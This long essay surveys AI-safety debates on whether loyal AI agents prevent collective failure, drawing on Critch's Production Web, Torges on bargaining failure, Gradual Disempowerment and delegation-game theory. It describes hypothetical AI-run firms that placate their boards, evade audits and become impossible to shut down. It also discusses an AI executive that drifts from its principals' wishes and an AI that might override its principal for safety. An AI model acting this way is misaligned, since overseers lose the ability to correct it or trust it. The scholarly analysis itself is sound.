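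Part of the problem is that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Eight agents can form 28 pairs, and 1,000 can form 499,500. On an exchange, each agent deals with one hub, so communication grows only in proportion to the number of agents. Stronger models might barter better, but they would face the same growth in pairs. The result supports Krier's emphasis on prices. It is also weak evidence against the hope, raised in reply to Critch, that loyal AIs would invent whatever bargaining methods they needed, because these agents knew about the right method but did not adopt it until somebody built it for them.

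Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to make better-designed markets practical. One example is deferred acceptance, a method for matching two groups, such as workers and employers, that the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. Each worker applies to their favourite employer. Employers provisionally keep the applicants they like best, up to the number of places they have, and reject the rest. Rejected workers apply to their next choice, and employers can drop a provisional applicant for one they prefer. This continues until no rejected worker has anywhere left to apply. At the end, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to their matches. The workers, who make the proposals, also have nothing to gain by lying about their preferences.

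The method needs long rankings from everybody, which people find tedious to produce. An AI agent could draw up a ranking from its user's description of what they want. It could also spot preferences the user had not put into words, for instance by noticing that a house-buyer kept choosing homes near parks.

Shahidi and colleagues are more guarded than Krier. They leave superintelligence out of their analysis and treat the net effect on people's welfare as an open empirical question. Price differences largely persisted after the arrival of the internet, although many economists had predicted that easy comparison shopping would eliminate them. Firms that face shrewd AI shoppers may respond by making their prices harder to compare.

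In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind share much of Krier's forecast but worry more about it. In one of their scenarios, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation. One gives way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user cares about more. They call a market like this a "sandbox economy", and its "permeability" is how far events inside it can affect the ordinary human economy. They expect a vast and highly permeable sandbox economy to emerge by accident unless people design it differently.

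Tomašev and colleagues compare the danger to the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers commonly blame on automated trading. If personal assistants haggle at ever higher speeds, similar shocks could reach everyday purchases. They suggest separate currencies for agents to partly insulate the rest of the economy, and AI overseers that can freeze suspicious transactions and pass the hardest cases to human experts. But no single actor controls how separate the agent economy is from the human one. They point out that people would have to solve a collective action problem to change this, so the safeguards depend on the kind of cooperation that AI bargaining is meant to produce.

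Tomašev and colleagues also propose auctions in which every user's agents get the same budget to bid for shared resources such as computing power. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if no one would prefer someone else's bundle to their own. They concede that a more capable agent might still bid better with the same budget, and that people without agents would need some other protection. For now they recommend small trials, such as running a university campus's energy grid this way.

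Some AI safety researchers extend the idea beyond markets, hoping that coalitions of people and AIs will get humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI by striking deals that benefit all their members. Members would need to understand the world and their own interests accurately, bargain efficiently, and have technology that shows whether others are keeping their promises without exposing anyone's secrets. Intent alignment helps most with the bargaining, since a loyal agent can represent its user, but it does not supply that technology or guarantee that users know what they want.

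Such a coalition would spend some of its gains on defences against threats like cyberattacks and engineered diseases, until even a powerful AI would rather join it than attack it. The plan fails if one actor is already strong enough to overpower everyone else. It also fails if defence takes so many more resources than attack that the members have nothing left to enjoy, and no one yet knows whether this is the case.

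People are still building the basic infrastructure. The British agency ARIA is funding ways for AI agents to coordinate securely on people's behalf through *Scaling Trust*, a programme worth nearly £50 million. Its centrepiece is an "Arena", a physical site in the UK where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and sell real products. ARIA expects to open it in early 2027.

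### Frictions worth keeping

A reader who commented on Krier's essay at the Cosmos Institute, which published it, objected that some transaction costs are useful because the effort people put into something shows how much they want it or how good they are at it. The reader's example was job applications. A carefully tailored application used to be a sign of real interest, but AI lets anyone send out many of them.

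Shahidi and colleagues describe the same problem in hiring. It makes sense for each jobseeker to use AI, but employers then get a flood of applications, face higher screening costs and have a harder time finding the right person. The researchers expect platforms to deliberately reintroduce costs, for example by charging for each social media post. Cloudflare, a company that manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents for collecting their pages.

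The factory's neighbours could run into this too. If 300 of them give up an evening to attend a public hearing, the council learns that they care, but it learns very little from 10,000 objections that agents file for a cent each. Krier's scheme replaces the lost signal with a price. A resident who offers $500 for cleaner air does tell the council more than one who attends a meeting, but the offer also depends on what the resident can afford. A poor family with an asthmatic child may bid less than a rich one that merely dislikes the smell.

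Negotiations can also become expensive even when each message costs very little. People usually want to finish haggling because their time is valuable. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an AI agent is limited mainly by computing power, so it could start bargaining over a summer 2027 rental in January 2026 and hold many other negotiations at the same time. If extra computing power wins a larger share of a deal, both sides have a reason to keep buying more. The factory and its neighbours could spend much of the $1 million they have to divide on arguing over how to split it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, more optimistically, that the extra computing power could go towards finding out what people want and building consensus. Which happens probably depends on whether the agents are looking for a better deal or arguing over the terms of one they have already found.

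Another commenter on Krier's essay expected bottlenecks because sellers often have little to gain from bargaining with each customer, even if refusing loses them some business. This commenter wanted fairly large organisations to act as intermediaries between individuals and the market, and thought Krier had paid too little attention to mid-sized institutions.

### What Krier leaves to the state

Krier's scheme still needs a government. If a lorry's agent agrees to pay for entering a street and the haulage company then refuses to pay, a court must be able to force it to. He calls this a "non-negotiable role for the state". The state would also define property rights and enforce criminal law. A commenter doubted that this would be enough, since someone with a much more powerful agent might cheat the payment system and bribe whoever came to enforce the rules. Krier expects the cost of agents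 to fall until rich and poor have similar ones, as they now have similar phones, and he suggests vouchers for people who cannot afford one. He has less of an answer for cases where the state itself might break a deal, which he admits is "a tricky challenge".

He also excludes catastrophic risks. Krier accepts that bargaining agents can do little to stop someone planning to release a deadly pathogen, because that person isn't looking for a deal. If a discovery allowed a single person to threaten civilisation, he would want the state to ban its use, whatever anyone offered to pay. He does think the same AI systems could help governments coordinate and respond faster.

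Prices also fail in these cases for a practical reason. A price restrains whoever causes a harm only if they can pay for it and the victims are alive to collect. The factory can pay $5 million, but a company whose AI might kill everyone could not pay for the damage, so its agent might ignore much of the risk.

The scheme doesn't cover the race between states A and B, because the race threatens a catastrophe and no court can enforce a bargain between them. Krier hopes that methods people first use to settle disputes over parking or an office thermostat could eventually be scaled up to city planning and national public goods, and "perhaps one day" to disputes between states. Until then, a deal to stop the race would have to come from governments and the AIs that advise them.

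## The case that loyal AI leaves collective failure in place

Critics of the optimistic argument mostly accept that a loyal AI would be useful to its principal. They doubt that giving one to every company, government and citizen would prevent collective failure. The principals might never bargain, or their AIs might bargain and fail. Ordinary people might also have nothing left to bargain with.

### The Production Web

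In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch imagines that software firms start to sell a "management assistant" that studies a company's cash flow, workflows and office politics and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers discover that it can run their teams directly, and companies that keep humans in charge fall behind. Automated companies in construction, property, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, and robot factories join them. Within a few years most of these companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages. Critch calls this group of companies, which needs nothing from any business outside it, the "production web".

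For a while almost everyone is happy, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. The low prices make the companies hard to challenge in court, since American competition law focuses mostly on harm to consumers. The companies also trade too fast for ordinary banks and switch to digital currencies, so auditors can no longer trace their payments. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely placate them. By the time everyone agrees that something has gone wrong, people rely on the factories for basic needs and can no longer shut them down. The companies then have no reason to please anyone, and they gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need to live.

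Critch tells the story several times with different details but the same ending. In one version, software engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand regular reports on what the companies spend and how society benefits. Some countries then relax their rules to attract the companies, their economies boom, and stricter countries either follow or lose influence. People eventually ask their governments to shut the web down, but that would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them.

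These variations illustrate what Critch calls a "robust agent-agnostic process", a course of events that carries on regardless of who takes each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because different people can lead at different times. Changing the whole group's mind may be easier than keeping one friend away from the restaurant.

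In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going. Faster companies grow and slower ones shrink no matter who runs them, so making one chief executive more conscientious mostly moves that company's customers to a rival. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch with the concept, recommended in a comment (as tkgilbert) looking at the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies, unions or captured regulators, before looking at what particular firms do.

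Critch thinks war can work this way too. In his example, two countries each promise to annihilate the other if their sensors detect an attack. In one version a machine carries out the threat, and in the other human officers are ordered to. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, because the danger comes from using threats to deter threats. The version with officers is less convincing. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a warning of incoming American missiles as a malfunction because he judged it to be false, so it can matter a good deal whether a person or a machine takes a step.

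Critch wants AI systems and companies to have strong preferences against human extinction, and he also wants companies to face less competitive pressure and deal with one another more cooperatively. He called both kinds of remedy valuable and arguably necessary, but thought researchers were neglecting cooperation. Because companies already have commercial reasons to make their AI do what they want, he expected a new researcher to do more good by studying how companies and countries with powerful AI will bargain and govern one another, which he said involves a lot of work on fairness and transparency.

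Critch told Shulman he thought a race to the bottom was at least three times as likely as a takeover by one system, which fits that priority. Both estimates were well below what he would have said about three years earlier, a drop he credited to computer scientists' greater willingness to discuss bad outcomes and to government pressure on the technology industry. The comparison supports his priority only if research on bargaining can reduce the larger risk. Critch thought it could, but he does not try to prove it in his post.

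The readers who blamed misalignment have some grounds in the story, because Critch describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of training. In the comments he offered a scenario that is harder to attribute to misalignment. Two rival cultures both want to preserve human values. Within one, a subculture forms that cares only about growth, and its AIs serve it faithfully. The change is too subtle for leaders to call a meeting about. That culture pulls ahead, and by the time it threatens its rival, its own leaders can no longer restrain the subculture. The rival then lets a similar one grow. The trouble comes from the people the AIs loyally serve, though Christiano questioned why such a subculture would pull ahead.

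### Loyal negotiators who cannot agree

In most of Critch's stories, nobody negotiates about the real problem. Jesse Clifton, who studies conflict between AI systems, is more concerned with negotiations that fail. His 2019 research agenda covers bargaining failure, in which each side ends up much worse off than under some available deal. Stefan Torges built on that agenda, with substantial help from Clifton, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* (2021). He argued that aligned AIs could fail at bargaining in ways that cause human extinction, and that people can't safely leave the AIs to solve this.

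Torges starts with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Both governments would have regarded nuclear war as a moral catastrophe, so in a broad sense they shared human values, but they still came close to starting one. He argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding it. The real leaders avoided war by making a deal, so the crisis is better evidence that bargaining can nearly fail than that it usually fails.

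One reason superintelligence might not be enough is that there can be several good deals, and each side may prefer a different one. Torges illustrates this with a game called Bach or Stravinsky. Anna and Ben want to go to a concert together, but Anna prefers Stravinsky and Ben prefers Bach. The numbers below are illustrative, with Anna's listed first.

| | Ben goes to Stravinsky | Ben goes to Bach |
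|---|---|---|
| **Anna goes to Stravinsky** | 5, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Anna goes to Bach** | 0, 0 | 3, 3 |

Stravinsky gives the larger total, 7 against 6, while Bach gives equal shares. Suppose Anna's AI has learned to maximise the total and Ben's has learned to split things evenly. Both proposals are reasonable, but if neither AI gives way, Anna and Ben get nothing. Making the AIs more intelligent doesn't help much, because neither has made a mistake.

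An AI that accepts whatever the other side offers is easy to exploit, so its makers may build it to refuse unfair offers, or it may learn to do so from human examples. Two such AIs may end up fighting if their standards of fairness differ. Torges imagines one AI making a take-it-or-leave-it offer to divide some territory, with war if the other refuses. If the first offers its rival 30 per cent as a fair share and the second is committed to refusing anything under 40 per cent, they fight. Real opponents can usually fight a little and then talk again, but Torges answers that very destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments might leave no second chance.

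Torges finds some evidence for incompatible ideas of fairness in experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Average offers from Western university students are usually 42 to 48 per cent, whereas average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25 to 57 per cent. Most studies also find that people cooperate less with partners from another culture than with partners from their own. Torges considers this only weak evidence, since the players may have distrusted strangers.

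The AIs may also start with different beliefs about each other, which game theorists call priors. Suppose A threatens war unless B makes a concession. B would lose 20 by conceding and 100 in a war, so it should concede only if it thinks there is more than a 20 per cent chance that A will carry out the threat. A assumes that B puts the chance at 50 per cent, and commits itself to the threat. B puts it at 10 per cent and refuses. They go to war even though both AIs calculated correctly from their own priors. Torges points out that no rule of rationality determines a single correct prior, and that in machine learning a prior could depend on incidental details such as the random numbers that training starts from.

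Kosoy and Shulman expected loyal AIs to work out better ways to bargain by themselves. Torges replies that there are "incompatibility problems all the way down". To choose a common rule for dividing gains, the AIs would have to bargain over the rule, because each possible rule favours one of them. He accepts that sufficiently reasonable AIs might agree through discussion on principles that both can accept. But he sees no guarantee that training will make them reasonable in this way, and it might already have fixed their preferences.

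He thinks the people developing AI are better placed to solve the problem because they know less. In the concert game, a developer who can't tell whether its AI will end up in Anna's position or Ben's expects 3.5 from Stravinsky and 3 from Bach. Its rival expects the same, so both prefer Stravinsky and their interests don't conflict. They could then train their systems to bargain in compatible ways, for instance by giving the people who supervise training the same instructions. Once they agree on a method, neither gains by departing from it, so the agreement needs little enforcement. They could also build one system together, so their AIs wouldn't need to bargain, but merging two organisations is expensive.

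Developers might still fail to agree. If one is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to its choices. In a close race, each may set its system's habits before seeing what the other has done, and a series of releases gives each a reason to hold out for the arrangement it prefers. Torges's argument also doesn't show how often well-trained AIs would fail in this way, but it gives a reason not to assume that they never will.

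### States and markets that need people less

A deal also requires each side to have something the other wants. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Duvenaud and colleagues argue that economies and states serve people as well as they do partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They think implicit influence matters more. Institutions have to look after people to some extent because they can't run without human work and thought. This influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived without it.

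Kulveit and colleagues give the example of a cup of coffee, which customers can reliably buy because farmers, drivers and baristas earn a living by supplying it and because the customers earn money too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy, and workers' share of national income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. If AI takes over the work, wages disappear by default, and consumers lose most of their influence over what the economy produces. They also include a simplified model, inspired by simulations that Korinek ran with a co-author, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI can do every job. If that is right, people could feel richer than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

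States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can neglect their citizens more easily. The comparison is suggestive, but rentier states vary. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Institutions that are already strong might therefore survive a shift to AI profits.

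Loyal AI makes one part of this problem worse. Soldiers and police can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, and a government that abuses the people its forces come from risks a coup. This check weakens as security forces serve their ruler more faithfully. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI systems under successful control would not challenge authority out of personal conviction, which makes them attractive to governments that value control.

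They think culture has depended on people in a similar way. Ideas have needed human minds to spread, so an ideology that destroyed its followers tended to die out with them. If AIs can write, recommend and pass on ideas among themselves, a harmful one could outlive the people it harms. This is more speculative than the argument about wages and taxes. Their closest example, which did little harm, is "Sydney", a volatile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People wrote about it, their writing became training data, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out something similar in models from other companies.

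Giving each person a loyal AI assistant would strengthen explicit control, because people would understand their situation better and organise more easily. But it would not make others need those people. Suppose 1,000 dock workers can cost a port's owner $1 million a day by striking. Their AI representatives can use that threat to bargain for up to $1,000 a day per worker. Once machines run the port, a strike costs the owner nothing, so the owner has no reason to offer anything, even though the representatives are as loyal and clever as before.

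The workers could ask the state to tax the owner and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people would then depend on the state for their income just as the state stopped depending on them for taxes. The owner would also have money to spend on lobbying and shaping public opinion. They expect economic, cultural and political power to reinforce each other in this way, so they don't trust any one of the three to keep the others in check.

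Greenblatt answered that people should make their deals while they still have power. Kulveit and colleagues think this will be difficult because each step benefits whoever takes it, and those who hold back lose ground to those who don't. They distinguish a milder outcome, in which people stay rich but control a shrinking share of a booming economy, from one in which people can't meet their basic needs. Greenblatt had reckoned that feeding everyone would be cheap, but AI industries could bid up the price of land and energy until it wasn't. Whether people could afford food would then depend on what they owned or what the state gave them.

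The paper doesn't estimate how likely any of this is, but it suggests ways to tell whether it is happening, such as measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. It also says that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

### Perfect control with poor results

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a mathematical version of the claim that loyal AIs can produce terrible results. It studies games in which each principal hands every decision to its own AI agent. Every principal and every agent assigns a value to each outcome, and an agent's values may differ from its principal's.

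In their first example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the beach, but if both choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's score by 3 on the motorway or 2 by the beach. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and score 3. Neither car has disobeyed its passenger, assuming the scores match exactly what the passengers want. If one car took the beach instead, the average would rise to 4, but that car would score only 2, so its passenger would agree only in return for a payment. A payment of 2 would leave both passengers with 4.

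Sourbut and colleagues describe such games with four measures, each of which runs from 0 to 1.

| Measure | What it captures | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How closely an agent's preferences match its principal's | Put both sets of preferences on a common scale, then subtract half the distance between them from 1 |
| Individual capability | How well an agent pursues its own preferences | How far it gets from its worst possible response to the other agents (0) towards its best (1) |
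| Collective alignment | How far the agents want the same things | Subtract from 1 the average distance between each agent and an imaginary agent that cares only about the group's welfare, giving more weight to agents with stronger preferences |
| Collective capability | How well the agents overcome their differences | For fully capable agents, the share they close of the gap between the worst result of self-interested play and the best available average |

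Control is perfect when both individual measures equal 1. This requires more than intent alignment, because the agent must also be fully competent. Sourbut and colleagues prove that even with perfect control, principals can lose almost the full range of possible payoffs. In one prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 0.99 if both cooperate and 0.01 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and its victim gets 0. Perfectly controlled agents both defect, so their principals average 0.01 instead of 0.99, a loss of 98 per cent of the range. Other payoffs can bring the loss arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. In the race between states A and B, where payoffs run from 0 to 4, the loss is half the range, because each state gets 1 instead of 3.

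Making the agents' interests more alike doesn't necessarily prevent collective failure. In the traveller's dilemma, an airline loses two identical suitcases and asks each owner to claim between $2 and $100. In its best-known form, the airline pays both of them the lower claim, plus $2 for whoever claimed less and minus $2 for whoever claimed more. If both claim $100, either can gain a dollar by claiming $99 instead. The same reasoning applies to $99, and so on down until both claim $2. Their payments never differ by more than $4, so their interests are almost identical, yet rational agents end up with $2 each instead of $100. Sourbut and colleagues use a version of this game to prove that collective alignment can approach 1 while the loss approaches its maximum. People who play the game often claim far more than $2 when the bonus is small, so the proof depends on agents that are strictly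 rational and do nothing to cooperate.

The paper's main theorem puts a limit on the principals' loss. If control is perfect and the agents' scores are on the same scale as their principals', it reduces to this:

average loss ≤ (1 − collective capability) × (best available average − average from the worst self-interested play)

In the race, the best average is 3 and self-interested play gives 1. The states can lose up to 2 points each on average with no collective capability, at most 1 with a collective capability of 0.5, and nothing with a collective capability of 1.

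In these terms, the optimistic argument assumes that agents will have a collective capability close to 1 once they are loyal and clever. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures can take any combination of values, so brilliant, loyal agents could cooperate badly, but this doesn't show that real ones would. The paper doesn't specify how agents might cooperate, whether through commitments, communication, norms or institutions, so it doesn't establish how easily they would learn to.

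The paper describes a game in which fully rational agents reach the ideal outcome, but agents that make small mistakes can end up with almost the worst one. Even when all the agents are perfectly capable and loyal, their principals are guaranteed only a Pareto-efficient outcome, which may not have the largest total. Suppose one option gives two principals 4 and 0 points, and another gives them 0 and 3. If the second principal's agent counts each of its principal's points double, the agents compare 4 with 6 and choose the second option. All the agents have been loyal, but the group gets 3 points instead of 4.

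Sourbut and colleagues also ran simulations in which they held three of the measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 random games with about ten outcomes for each value. The principals' average welfare rose with every measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to the ease of coordinating in small games. The same broad pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes. However, the simulations contained no AI systems. The program computed which outcomes met a given level of collective capability and averaged over them, so most of the link between that measure and welfare was built into the method.

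In another test, they tried to estimate the measures from samples of play in 100 random games. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability, because an observer who only sees agents with fixed abilities may never see the better outcomes those agents missed. But the observer in this test could see how much every sampled outcome was worth to both agents and principals. Nobody can read a real AI's preferences that way, so the result probably makes checking loyalty look easier than it is. It still suggests that a buyer who has established that an AI is loyal would not thereby know how well it will work with other people's AIs.

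### What the critics share and where they differ

These writers all see some value in alignment research. Critch and the delegation games paper treat it as one of several things a good outcome needs, and Torges and Kulveit's group say it is insufficient. They all think the remaining danger lies in relations between principals, where making each AI more obedient does little to help and, in the case of a security force, may do harm.

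Critch and Torges disagree about how much it would help to improve bargaining. Critch would count a bargain to slow things down as success, and he wants researchers to make one possible. Torges thinks skilful bargainers could still fail if their makers had not given them compatible ideas of a fair deal. In the delegation games model, both problems can be treated as low collective capability.

The problem in *Gradual Disempowerment* fits the model less well. The model gives every principal an agent and keeps the value of each outcome fixed, but Kulveit and colleagues describe people whose bargaining position worsens over time because others need them less. The dock workers' representatives could cooperate flawlessly with the port's owner and reach an efficient deal that gives the workers almost nothing. Better bargaining methods would help those workers only if they used them before the machines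 arrived.

The proposed remedies also require people to cooperate before highly capable AIs exist to help arrange it. Developers would have to agree on how to train their systems, and companies or countries would have to accept less competition. Shulman had made much the same point about timing, so he and the critics disagree less about when the danger is greatest than about what AI could do to help afterwards.

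## Whether these failures are failures of alignment

Critics described scenarios in which loyal AI systems drift into catastrophe, and Christiano and Shulman replied that the systems in those scenarios were not loyal. If they are right, ordinary alignment research already addresses most of what the critics fear. Otherwise, companies could get the AI they asked for and still cause a disaster. Much of the debate was about one example, an automated chief executive.

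### The board that stops checking in

Critch added detail to the example in the comments on *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. At first the executive has regular "alignment check-ins", where the directors tell it how its decisions have differed from what they want. When the board cancels these meetings to keep pace with rivals, the executive may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

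Critch considered this executive highly aligned because it follows the order to speed up and keeps the directors content, given the competition they face. But he didn't think its alignment would make it good at bargaining with other companies. In his account, the machines agree on simple goals, such as producing more, but not on complicated ones, such as safeguarding what people value. By the time oxygen runs short, they have drifted far from human values, each with its board's approval.

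Christiano considered the executive plainly misaligned. He thought that keeping people happy with each decision while moving further and further from what they really want was a central example of what alignment research is meant to prevent. He compared the executive to an assistant that takes your belongings and won't give them back when you ask. Even if you could prevent this only through daily checks that stop the assistant from working quickly, it would still be misaligned. Christiano thought a loyal executive could keep up with its rivals and still answer to its shareholders, so he found it a mystery that the shareholders in Critch's story do so badly.

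Christiano's objection applies to an executive that knows what is happening. His definition of alignment allows for honest mistakes, so an executive that honestly failed to foresee a famine would still be aligned. He allowed that the AIs, like people, might not see the danger, though he found it hard to say how that could happen without a clearer account of what was going wrong.

Another commenter suggested that the two men were imagining different kinds of check-in. If a small team can do one in a couple of days, the executive was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and steady oversight could keep it aligned as long as competition left time for it. If a check-in takes a large fraction of the effort it took to train the system, the executive was badly misaligned all along. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI became more capable, while Critch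 expected them to stay fairly easy but become too slow for a company that wanted to survive.

### Alignment as a yes-or-no matter or a matter of degree

Critch thought Christiano was using "aligned" as a yes-or-no word. Critch used it for a quantity that can rise or fall, because he expected research to increase alignment without ever perfecting it. He also thought it dangerous to treat a number close to 1 as if it were 1, because 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero rather than 1.

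That sum describes the risk of irreversible harm better than the risk of mistakes that can be undone. If an executive makes a million decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing irreversible harm, such harm is almost certain. If the board can notice and undo mistakes, the same error rate leaves it with about 100 to fix. Cancelling the check-ins makes it more likely that mistakes will become irreversible.

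One reader tried to capture Critch's worry in a simple model, in which two AI systems each give 90 per cent of their weight to human values and 10 per cent to controlling resources. Training has taught both to play an equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. If the only equilibrium is a ruthless contest for resources, they make the Earth uninhabitable even though each is mostly aligned. The same reader doubted that real systems would behave this way. An AI that acted as its users would approve on reflection would refuse to play such an equilibrium, and a system that bargained so badly would probably also be bad at acquiring resources.

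Christiano was willing to talk about degrees of alignment, but he still held that Critch's story is risky exactly to the extent that its systems are misaligned. The questions that matter for the optimistic argument have different answers under the two uses of "alignment".

| Question | Christiano's use | Critch's use |
|---|---|---|
| Is the automated executive aligned? | No | Highly at first, then less and less |
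| Could aligned AI lead to the Production Web? | Only if the AI fails to see it coming | Yes, because boards trade alignment for speed |
| Will commercial pressure produce aligned AI? | Not reliably | Largely, because companies want AI that does what they ask |
| Where would another researcher help most? | Alignment | Bargaining and governance |

The optimistic argument holds only if companies have aligned AI and aligned AI is enough to prevent disaster. Christiano's strict standard for alignment makes it easier to believe that aligned AI is enough, but harder to believe that companies will have it. He expected people to be reasonably happy with misaligned systems that appeared to do a good job, kept the board satisfied and passed the best available audits. Critch's looser standard is easier for companies to meet, but meeting it guarantees much less. Combining Critch's confidence that industry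 will supply alignment with Christiano's confidence that alignment prevents disaster therefore uses "alignment" in two different senses.

Critch said he would change his priorities if trillion-dollar companies stopped trying to make their systems do what the companies want. Christiano replied that in Critch's own story the companies are trying and failing. He also argued for working on alignment early because few people were doing so in 2021, a research field is hard to expand quickly, and AI might advance too fast for anyone to solve the problem at the last minute.

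Even a strictly aligned AI would not necessarily prevent one kind of disaster. The critic who put the two-team example to Greenblatt imagined an AI that tells its owner it can build a successor. The successor has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, but if it is, the owner will beat the competition. The AI asks whether the owner wants this, and the owner says yes. The AI has told the truth and followed its instructions. If rivals keep forcing the same choice and the odds don't improve, the chance that ten successive AIs are all aligned is about 35 per cent.

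A loyal AI would therefore stop its principal from drifting into a disaster that only the AI could foresee. It would not necessarily stop a principal who understood the odds and accepted them. An AI that refused to go along might be safer for everyone, but it would be putting its own judgement, or other people's interests, above its principal's wishes. Shulman's remaining worry about the great powers is that they might knowingly take enormous risks, which loyal AIs would not necessarily prevent.

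### What it costs to keep caring about people

Boards in Critch's story give up alignment because keeping it makes them less competitive. He expected organisations that use their resources only to acquire more to beat those that also want, for instance, people to have good relationships with their children. Christiano thought such values would reduce competitiveness far too little to matter. He wrote that if the average saving rate is 99 per cent, someone who saves 95 per cent would lose about half of their share of the world by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

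The loss is smaller than that under a simple assumption: everyone earns the same return, and each fortune grows in proportion to the share of income that its owner saves. When the economy has grown 10,000-fold, the 95 per cent saver's fortune has grown by a factor of 10,000^(0.95/0.99), or about 6,900. The saver's share of the economy is then its original size multiplied by

10,000^(0.95/0.99 − 1) ≈ 0.69

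The saver loses about 31 per cent of the share. Losing half would take growth of about 28 million-fold. So Christiano's conclusion that the loss is slow still holds, and on this assumption his case is a little stronger than he made it.

But it depends heavily on how much people can save. The table uses the same formula for one small saver in an economy where the average is 99 per cent.

| Share of income saved | Portion of original economic share left after 10,000-fold growth |
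|---|---|
| 95% | 69% |
| 90% | 43% |
| 75% | 11% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 25% | 0.1% |

Christiano put the present global saving rate at only 25 per cent. People who kept saving at that rate would be about ten times richer after that growth, but would have lost almost all of their relative influence. The formula also assumes that people spend out of income. Someone who spent 5 per cent of their wealth every year, while everyone else spent 1 per cent, would keep only about 2 per cent of their original share if the growth took a century.

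Christiano answers that a group could pay for a rapidly rising quality of life for everyone out of a small part of its initial wealth and invest the rest, so the share spent on caring for people would shrink as its wealth grew. Suppose a fortune of 100 earns 10 per cent a year and its owner spends 1 a year on keeping people well. The owner eventually falls 10 per cent behind a rival who spends nothing, and that percentage gap then stops growing. At a return of 100 per cent a year, the gap is 1 per cent. This holds only if the cost of looking after people stays roughly level, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI industries will bid up the price of land and energy.

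He also cited Shulman's argument about two civilisations spreading through space, one that wants to fill the universe with happy lives and one that only wants to expand. The first can send out probes that travel as fast as possible and carry instructions to turn to welfare later. If the instructions slow the probes by a trillionth, they will be a hundredth of a light year behind after 10 billion light years. The economist Robin Hanson agreed that this could work, but said it required a great deal of foresight and self-control. Companies may find it harder to be patient than probes designed to be, because their shareholders may want results this year.

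Critch accepted that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he was concerned about the early stages, when several groups have powerful AI and small advantages can build up without alarming any regulator. Christiano asked why, in Critch's example of two rival cultures, the growth-minded one should outgrow people who care about human flourishing but still invest most of their money. Critch answered that such people could often gain influence most easily by investing in the growth-minded firms or copying them. Those firms would also cooperate easily, because they all want the same simple thing.

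The last point resembles a suggestion Christiano attributed to Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, that groups with uniform values may beat groups with mixed ones because they coordinate better. Christiano thought it did not fit Critch's story, where the firms compete. An American widget maker that gave its methods to a Chinese rival would lose money, and one with a monopoly would charge the most profitable price. Critch replied that two automated monopolies could agree to charge each other less if both gained. But two loyal AIs could make the same deal on behalf of people with richer values, so the possibility of such deals does not alone explain why the growth-minded would win.

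The savings formula shows roughly how large an advantage Critch's argument needs. For the more humane firms to fall to a tenth of their original share while the economy grows 10,000-fold, the economy would have to grow about a third faster than they do throughout. A few percentage points of extra saving could not produce such a gap. Slow human decisions might, if a company that consults its board takes a week to decide something that a rival settles in a second. As Christiano pointed out, that disadvantage disappears if the AI is loyal enough to act well without supervision. It returns if directors cannot tell whether their AI is that loyal and the company has to pay for assurance that rivals are willing to skip.

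Taxes already move far more from high savers to low savers than Christiano's example required, and he thought countries with low taxes would win out only very gradually. War between blocs, which worried him more, could take away people's property much faster.

### Whose AI it is

Critch and Christiano mostly wrote as if the executive had a clear principal. But a company is a legal body, and serving it is not the same as serving its owners. One commenter pointed out that a firm can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, trapping and exploiting customers who also own its shares, or ruining a competitor in which the shareholder has invested. An AI that maximised the share price would be loyal to the company in all three cases, but the shareholder could end up worse off.

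Kulveit expects this to be the normal situation. He assumes that an institution's AI systems will follow its interests, even against the people nominally in charge. He thinks chief executives and prime ministers already spend much of their time serving the organisations they lead, often without noticing. He doubts that today's AI systems are aligned with individual people, and thinks nobody is seriously trying to align them that way. In his view, anyone who expects an AI "aligned to you personally" is assuming a redistribution of power that has not happened.

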